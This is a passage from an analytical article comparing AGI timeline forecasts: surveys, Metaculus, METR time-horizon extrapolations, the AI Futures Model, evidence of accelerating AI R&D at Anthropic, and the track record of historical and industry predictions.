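The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so if the probability rises steadily between those points, the year is halfway between 2050 and 2065, or roughly 2057. The Forecasting Research Institute's heading, "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", leaves out the condition. Reading it as an even chance of AGI by 2050 overstates the overall chance, which is about 40%.

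Even 2057 is only approximate, because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median year. Suppose one expert is certain that AGI will arrive before 2100 and has a median year of 2070. A second gives it an 80% chance and, if it arrives, a median of 2040. A third gives it a 45% chance and a median of 2050, again if it arrives. The group medians are 80% and 2050, as in the real panel. But the first expert's overall median is 2070, the second's is in the 2040s, and the third thinks AGI probably won't arrive this century. The median of those three answers is therefore 2070, not 2057. Getting the right figure would require calculating each expert's overall median before combining the results.

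Surveying the same people again makes it easier to tell whether they have changed their minds. In the first and eighth waves, about nine months apart, panellists predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 on the scale is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, so the shift was modest.

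The panel's first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), drew criticism for a question about how far AI would have come by the end of 2030, which offered scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress. Critics said even the slow scenario was ambitious, because in it AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and could make a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Panellists who expected less had no lower option. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

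The critics' other objection was more damaging. The institute had asked what percentage of panellists would pick each scenario in 2030, then reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But a panellist who was almost sure that progress would be moderate could still have answered 23%, if they expected that share of the panel to call it rapid. The author explained that asking people to predict one another's judgements makes it possible to reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. That's a good reason to ask the question, but the answers still aren't probabilities of each scenario. The institute had corrected the wording by early December 2025. The AGI question in wave 8 also relies on the panel's later judgement, but it doesn't have this problem because it asks directly for the probability that a majority will agree.

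### Metaculus and the 2022 tournament

Anyone can join Metaculus, enter a probability distribution and revise it at any time, so the combined forecast can respond to news within days. The forecast depends heavily on how AGI is defined. On 31 October 2022, the median was 2028 for a weaker version of AGI and 2040 for a stronger one, according to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. Grace and colleagues cite Metaculus medians of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) gives a median of 2033 for early 2026, with a 25% chance by 2029. The article misreports the date from the 2023 researcher survey, so its other figures need some caution. If they are right, the Metaculus median was two years later in early 2026 than in 2025.

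In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts, discussing them in teams and writing explanations. They had incentives to be accurate and to help others become more accurate. One question was when an "advanced AI" would arrive, meaning one that could pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult video game. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. Only about a third of the participants answered this question, and nine of those who did were specialists in the relevant field.

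Another question was whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, which makes its arrival depend on one philosopher's recognition. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050. A follow-up survey defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour, or transform the world as profoundly. Superforecasters gave that only a 13% chance by 2070. The two forecasts don't plainly contradict each other, because the questions differ and many more superforecasters answered the second, but either could have been quoted as a superforecaster estimate for AGI.

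These sources also influence one another. Some tournament teams cited the Metaculus forecasts and the AI Impacts survey as reasons for expecting AI sooner. Similar dates from a survey, a forecasting site and a tournament are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if each group had worked alone.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

It is too early to score forecasts of AGI by 2050, but AI progress has already outpaced some of the shorter-term forecasts. In wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the record for software tasks was 1.5 hours at 80% success.

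| Group | Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already met the public's forecast for the end of the year and nearly met those of the other two groups. Reaching eight hours would take less than one and a half more doublings, so the panellists' forecasts of 2030 and 2037 began to look late almost as soon as they were made.

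By 2025, the answers to 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Four of the 38 were about AI. Three of these concerned scores on tests of language models, and the fourth concerned when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard it reached in July 2025. Across the four, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Both groups expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, so they weren't cautious about all technology.

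These results complicate a common criticism of the researcher surveys, that the respondents know about AI but have no training in forecasting. Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents aren't expert forecasters, but reply that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. Superforecasters, who have a proven forecasting record, were about as accurate as the experts over all 38 questions, and did worse on AI. Averaging did help, as the group's median was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts. However, averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions, so if nearly everyone underestimates the pace of progress, the average will too.

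In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds this shared error in more recent forecasts, including some Todd made as a LEAP panellist. AI researchers in the December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those in September 2026, the same month AI Impacts published the survey. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

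Coding forecasts became outdated even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026. According to Todd, AI had reached 53% before the end of 2025.

Some forecasters have done much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews predictions of benchmark scores for the end of that year. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were fairly close on most of the other tests, but their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts for 2025 underestimated company revenue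 but overestimated *salience*, meaning how much AI matters to the public compared with other issues.

The AGI dates may also be too late, but the errors on benchmarks don't show by how much. As Todd points out, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. LEAP's version of AGI requires AI to outperform professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is far more than a high score on a mathematics test. The tournament doesn't help much in choosing between long-term forecasters either, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views about risks by 2100.

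It also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. Individual superforecasters and experts didn't beat either rule. The group's median may have done slightly better than assuming no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit simple rules, so the result might not hold if the pace of AI suddenly changed.

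## Dates calculated from trends in AI capability

Some forecasters calculate a date instead of asking people for one. They choose a measure of AI capability, fit a trend to its past values, decide what value would count as reaching the milestone, and extend the trend to that value. Anyone can check the arithmetic, which is an advantage over a survey. But the choice of threshold and the assumption that the trend will continue are still judgements.

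In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known early forecast of this kind, called "biological anchors". Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train an AI system with as much computation as various biological processes use, ranging from a human brain growing up to the entire evolution of animals. The median date for transformative AI was about 2050. These thresholds were many orders of magnitude apart, and there was little evidence about which was right. Most later calculations start instead from what AI can do.

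### Extrapolating time horizons

The usual measure is now METR's time horizon. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems soon reach the top of most tests, and scores on different tests aren't comparable, so forecasters had no long trend to extend. METR got around this by timing skilled people on tasks of very different lengths. In the original 2025 study, the shortest took a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and the longest gave experts eight hours. For each AI, METR fitted a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks take humans longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

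An AI with a horizon of 27 hours fails half the time on tasks that take people 27 hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the AI itself works, which may be only minutes.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Suppose a forecaster decides that the milestone is a task that takes a person a full working year, or 2,000 hours. Then

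doublings needed = log<sub>2</sub>(2,000 / 27) ≈ 6.2

months needed = 6.2 × 3.6 ≈ 22,

which gives a date in autumn 2028. The 2025 study found a doubling time of seven months, and at that rate the same threshold is 43 months away.

| Threshold | Doublings from 27 hours | Date if horizons double every 3.6 months | Date if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | About September 2027 (9 months) | Mid-2028 (18 months) |
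| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | Autumn 2028 (22 months) | Mid-2030 (43 months) |

The forecast date depends heavily on both the growth rate and the threshold. 張 (2025), in *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主*, reports that Kinniment put a working month at 167 hours and that METR estimated at the time that AI could do month-long tasks by early 2030. The new figures make that date more than two years earlier with the same threshold.

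Errors in the time horizons probably have little effect on the forecast date. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, since some of those times come from very few attempts. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the doubling time could change, which would have a larger effect on the date.

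Multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have made progress look too fast while models were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range. But the best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so this effect can't explain the fast growth since then. Nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising at the same rate for tasks that take people many months.

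### What time horizons leave out

The tasks used to measure the time horizon are mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check. AI companies can use such tasks for reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever succeeds as a model practises. This training is harder when success is vague or slow to show, as in choosing a research direction. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that progress had accelerated on three of four capability measures, but those three were concentrated in programming and mathematics.

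METR's November update also tested judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff scored new tests of AI that models had designed and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A researcher's job includes both checkable work and judgement, so AI could reach a 2,000-hour horizon and still be unable to take over the job. The autumn 2028 date in the table applies to very long programming projects.

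Companies' own records suggest a larger problem. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at real tasks inside two AI companies and finds that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster.

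If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would equal five doublings, or a delay of about 18 months at the current rate. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because the length of task AI could handle at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. If so, the extrapolation has the wrong slope as well as the wrong starting point, and the dates could be off by many years. But four months at one company is a short period for estimating a slope. Staff also choose which tasks to give AI, and they may give it harder and vaguer ones as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

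### How the AI Futures Model works

A straight extrapolation leaves out the possibility that AI might speed up its own development, so the AI Futures Project built the AI Futures Model to include it. The model forecasts when the Automated Coder, which could replace a company's programmers, and the later Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

The model's central quantity is *effective compute*, which combines computing power with better algorithms. METR explains it as the extra computing power a developer would have needed, using the older algorithms, to match a newer AI. If a company doubles its computing power and finds algorithms that need half as much for the same result, its effective compute grows fourfold.

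The forecaster sets the amount of effective compute that an Automated Coder would require. In the original version, this meant choosing a time horizon that would be long enough and working out how much effective compute would produce it. The model then simulates a feedback loop:

1. Companies add computing power and improve their algorithms, so effective compute rises.
2. AI becomes able to do more of the coding, and later more of the choosing between experiments, a skill the group calls "research taste".
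3. Algorithms improve faster with this help, so effective compute rises faster.

*AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) lists shortages of electricity and chips, and delays in building data centres, as things that slow the loop down. Since August 2026 the model has also included the need for a company to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes an extremely fast acceleration less likely.

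### Revisions up to August 2026

In April 2025 the group had published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research by 2027. The December 2025 model gave much later dates. 一色 reports representative dates of May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human intelligence. The forecasters also give their own medians, which have since moved earlier:

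| Update | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came partly from new measurements and partly from an impression of one model. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known forecaster, cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because METR had revised its method and new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. On a plain extrapolation, the lower threshold removes 1.6 doublings and brings the date forward by about six months.

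By August the group had become less happy with time horizons as a basis for the model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that it's unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about how much quicker each doubling will be than the last, and small differences lead to very different dates. The group therefore added two other ways of setting the threshold, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They prefer coding uplift and give a simple version of it with three inputs.

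An uplift of 1 means no help, so the calculation assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

The evidence about current uplift is poor. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4, which is probably too high. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, starting at 1.04 would put the Automated Coder in spring 2030, and starting at 4 would put it in September 2027.

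The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The methods are not entirely independent, since coding ability, usefulness to programmers and revenue from coding products tend to rise together. The forecasters also remained very uncertain. In August Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance of arriving by October 2070.

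### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

The next revision came less than three months later, mainly because METR had found that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the findings at length. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

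The main public evidence is an index that combines Anthropic's benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This figure depends considerably on unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at public models could still see one jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and otherwise no change in pace.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't explain why it had lasted. Staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting them rather than doing research by itself. In informal polls, some said AI made them up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Staff can speed up much more than the company does, for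 instance if they have to wait for experiments to run.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Using that figure, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Taking 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale gives roughly the same result (2<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 1.74). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

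Other forecasters hadn't expected anything so fast either. In a 2025 pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts gave a median 20% chance, and ten superforecasters 8%, that effective compute would grow three times as fast over some two-year period before 2029. A threefold acceleration is much more than METR found at Anthropic, so those forecasts could still prove accurate. Both groups gave a median chance close to 20% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, which suggests that this would be useful to test.

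### The forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027

In November 2026 all the forecasters behind the update expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They compared several calculations:

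| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

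Most of these dates depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is little evidence that the data are right. The February 2027 date needs particular caution. To get it, the group ran the model with many combinations of settings and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. Three months earlier, these runs had been very unlikely under the model. Keeping only them is reasonable if the model was sound and its settings were slightly off. But if the model was missing something important, the remaining runs might match November 2026 for the wrong reasons and be no guide to 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and reached no strong conclusion.

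The 1.7 figure may also be too high. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the total acceleration were only 1.3-fold. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be about 1.2-fold. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so the low end of METR's range would be close to what he expected. If the acceleration were threefold, the high end of METR's range, even the November dates might be too late.

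### Disputes about the evidence

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and help others go faster.

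Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a motive to appear to be accelerating, but its public statements had been more cautious than METR's conclusions. In August the company said its models were not yet making two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said it was plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff hadn't expected a large acceleration either, which makes it harder to attribute the result to their prior beliefs.

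The measurements would have weaknesses even if Anthropic published everything. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that "messy" work may not have sped up as much. Progress from 2023 to 2025 might also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that found higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the change. This makes the 80% estimate less secure, but it doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only the growth of training compute. Money also buys staff, data and computing power for experiments.

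Evidence from other companies might show whether Anthropic's acceleration is typical, but less is available for Google. The data behind Naam's nine-minute figure cover only one period, so they can't show whether AI progress at Google has accelerated.

Google's leaders do say that AI is helping to develop the company's models. In October 2026, according to therandomarchivist's *2027*, co-founder Sergey Brin said Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai said on an earnings call that AI was already speeding up the training and release of Google's models, and predicted further acceleration over the next twelve months.

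Remarks like these are weaker evidence than METR's measurements, and Pichai was addressing investors. AI could be helping Google a lot without changing its overall pace, if other sources of progress were shrinking. In that case Anthropic's acceleration might not be typical of the industry. That would weaken the case for a general trend, but not necessarily for the 2027 date, since one company could build a Superhuman AI Researcher.

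On thezvi, Mowshowitz accepts most of METR's findings but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Past measurements are noisy, and with exponential growth, a small error in the rate of acceleration can change the forecast date by a lot. Unless someone slows development down, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028.

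This disagreement may be smaller than it appears, because Lifland and colleagues' forecast leaves out the chance of a deliberate slowdown, and Mowshowitz doesn't say whether the 2027 figure does too. A slowdown is plausible enough that forecasters should account for it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September, and Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause. If a forecaster puts the chance of arrival in 2027 only a little above 50% assuming no slowdown, even a modest chance of a slowdown would bring it below 50%.

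## How predicted dates are publicised and how they have fared

Most people learn of predicted dates from news reports quoting a well-known person, such as a professor in the 1960s or the head of an AI company today. Few read forecasting models or surveys of researchers. The predictions in the news usually come with less information than survey results do. The earliest were made almost seventy years ago, so many have already proved right or wrong.

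### Predictions from 1957 to 1972

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, an early learning machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The machine Rosenblatt's team later built could learn to tell simple shapes and letters apart, a limited form of seeing, but it could do none of the other things on the list. Today's language models descend from the same line of research, so the approach was more promising than its early failures suggested.

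Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the period's best-known predictions for Open Philanthropy and found that some were less extreme than their reputation suggests. In a 1957 talk, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after his deadline. Simon's most quoted prediction, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", is often dated to 1965 but is from 1960.

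Muehlhauser isn't sure that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But Simon's reason was comparative advantage, the economic principle that people and machines will each end up doing what they do *relatively* best. Even if machines could do every job, it might still be more efficient to leave some to people. So the context shows that Simon wasn't predicting the end of human work, but it doesn't much weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do by 1980, which turned out to be wrong.

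The mathematician I. J. Good made a forecast in 1959 that was closer to a modern one. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until between about 1972 and 1989, if anyone managed it within the next hundred years. In 1962 Good guessed that an explosion of machine-led science would come in 1978, and by 1970 the guess for an "ultraintelligent machine" was 1994, give or take ten years. Good's forecasts were inaccurate, though stating a range made them easier to check.

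The most notorious prediction of the period may not be genuine. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" was three to eight years away. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and later said that the quotation was "made up". Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust the article, which calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes a robot as fit to roam the Moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. However, Minsky was also optimistic in his own writing, predicting in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

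A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), the median answer was in 50 years, or 2022, and fewer than a third expected it by 1992. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares this survey with six early public statements and finds that the survey respondents were apparently more pessimistic about how soon AI would arrive. Some difference is to be expected, because a survey also reaches people who would never have volunteered a date.

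### The Lighthill report and the cost of disappointment

In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill published a review of AI for the Science Research Council, which funded university research. He concluded that no part of the field had yet had the major impact researchers had promised. One history that Muehlhauser quotes says the report "formed the basis" for the British government's decision to stop supporting AI research in all but two universities.

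Funding had already suffered in the United States. In 1966 an advisory committee found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text, and that none was expected soon. The government then cancelled all its funding for machine translation. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks such as the perceptron had serious limits, and funding for that research almost disappeared.

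Congress had also told the Pentagon's research agency to fund work with a military purpose instead of basic research, which would have hurt AI even if every prediction had come true. Historians disagree about how severe the downturn was. Muehlhauser cites Nils Nilsson, who thinks practical applications kept overall funding up and calls the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes". The British case is the clearest example of disappointment leading to funding cuts.

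The *sociology of expectations* studies how promises about a technology attract money and support. Harro van Lente, one of its founders, described a cycle in which researchers make a promise to win funding, and funders then treat the promise as a requirement. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), a review by Mads Borup, van Lente and colleagues, treats expectations as *performative*, meaning that expectations affect what happens as well as describing it. A promise can bring in investors and recruits, and persuade separate groups to work towards the same goal, long before anyone knows whether it will come true.

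On this account, bold dates help a field when it is young and endanger it later, which fits the British case well. But sincere and accurate predictions also attract money, so we can't conclude that a prediction is false just because it helps the person making it.

After 1973, few experts said human-level AI might arrive within a few decades. Muehlhauser thinks this was partly because they had learned from the earlier failures, and he knows of no expert survey on the question between 1972 and 2005.

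### Armstrong and Sotala's study of past predictions

In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. The paper reported that expert predictions contradicted each other considerably and were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from past predictions that had failed.

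A single forecaster can keep predicting a date about twenty years away, as Good did. His 1959 guess was 20 years ahead, his 1962 guess 16 and his 1970 guess 24. Perhaps such a date is attractive because it's close enough to interest people but far enough away that the forecaster will rarely have to answer for it.

Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts predict AI no better than non-experts turned out to be unreliable. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced it to a mistake in how they had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed. Experts may still be no better, but the study is no longer good evidence of that.

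AI Impacts points out a different problem in the comparison with failed predictions. Armstrong and Sotala compared past failures with all the predictions, rather than old predictions with recent ones. A prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a year less than 42 years away, so selecting failures favours shorter forecasts. And since human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2012, every prediction that had come due was bound to be wrong, just as every overdue prediction of powered flight was wrong in 1902.

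The sample may also be narrower than it looks. Muehlhauser examined a similar collection of forecasts and found that about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Futurists who read one another's work can easily arrive at similar dates.

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* gives two plausible reasons why published dates may be too early. Optimistic people are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. AI Impacts still considers predictions "potentially fairly informative". Published dates are probably somewhat too early, but nobody has shown by how much.

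### Dates from company leaders

The heads of AI companies now give dates much less than 15 to 25 years away, so the predicted dates arrive while they are still in charge. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, an unsigned website, lists their predictions. The table below combines some of its entries with other public statements by the same people.

| Who | When | What they predicted | By when | Status in early December 2026 |
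|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI) | April 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | September 2024 | Superintelligence, possibly in "a few thousand days" | Roughly 2030 to 2035 | Open |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | October 2024 | "Powerful AI" | 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| Elon Musk | November 2024 | AGI | 2026 | Less than a month left |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | January 2025 | AGI, "probably three to five years away" | 2028 to 2030 | Open |
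| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | AI does most software engineering from start to finish | July 2026 to January 2027 | Weeks left |

These people are predicting different things. Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, while Hassabis usually uses "AGI" to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have. The scorecard lists Altman's "few thousand days" as a prediction of AGI, but Altman's essay was about superintelligence, which is a much harder target. The scorecard also marks Altman wrong for saying in 2023 that AGI *could* be achieved by 2025. Saying that something could happen isn't really a forecast, so this remark should count neither for nor against Altman.

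Definitions also matter when a leader seems to keep postponing a date. In August 2023 Amodei said that something much like AGI might be two or three years away, and in January 2025 he again gave two to three years. The second forecast was for something more capable than the first, which was for an AI that would seem like a well-educated person over an hour's conversation. Critics see the two forecasts as a date that always stays the same distance ahead. Musk is harder to defend because, by one critic's account, he said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away.

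Amodei's latest prediction, made at the World Economic Forum in Davos, will be one of the easier ones to check. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports it alongside a remark by the head of Anthropic's coding tool that AI already wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. But people still decide what to build, check that it works and deal with it when it breaks.

Predicting early dates helps company leaders raise money and hire people, but the leaders may also believe these dates. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies developing them. A leader of such a company could therefore be honest and still give dates that are too early.

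However, these leaders see systems months before anyone else does. 80,000 Hours judges that they have been too optimistic but also among the most accurate about recent progress, and guesses that AGI will come later than they say, "but maybe only by a few years". METR's investigation at Anthropic has since strengthened the case for listening to them. Zvi Mowshowitz asks in *Quickly, There’s No Time* why people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. Still, a chief executive who has seen next year's model knows far more about next year than about 2032, so it makes sense to take these leaders' short-range predictions more seriously than their long-range ones.

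Leaders who only wanted to raise money would have little reason to announce a later date, so checking whether they move their dates in both directions is a useful test of sincerity. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks 15 forecasters from 2023 to April 2026, including Amodei and Hassabis, but not Altman or Musk. It defines this automation as AI being able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans, though FutureSearch admits that this is a stretch for some of the forecasts. FutureSearch also notes that most famous people in AI don't make precise predictions, or don't update them.

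Most of the forecasters tracked moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Over the following year, many moved them later, including Amodei, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. Amodei's move to a later date is some evidence that incentives don't fully determine what company leaders say.

It is a little worrying that the forecasters moved together like this. Forecasters who can tell which way they will revise next should make that revision now, and the FutureSearch post's author admits to roughly knowing the direction of the next one. The tracker also isn't independent of the people it tracks, because FutureSearch is one of the 15 and supplied forecasts for the scenario that made two of the others famous.

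### AI 2027 and its title year

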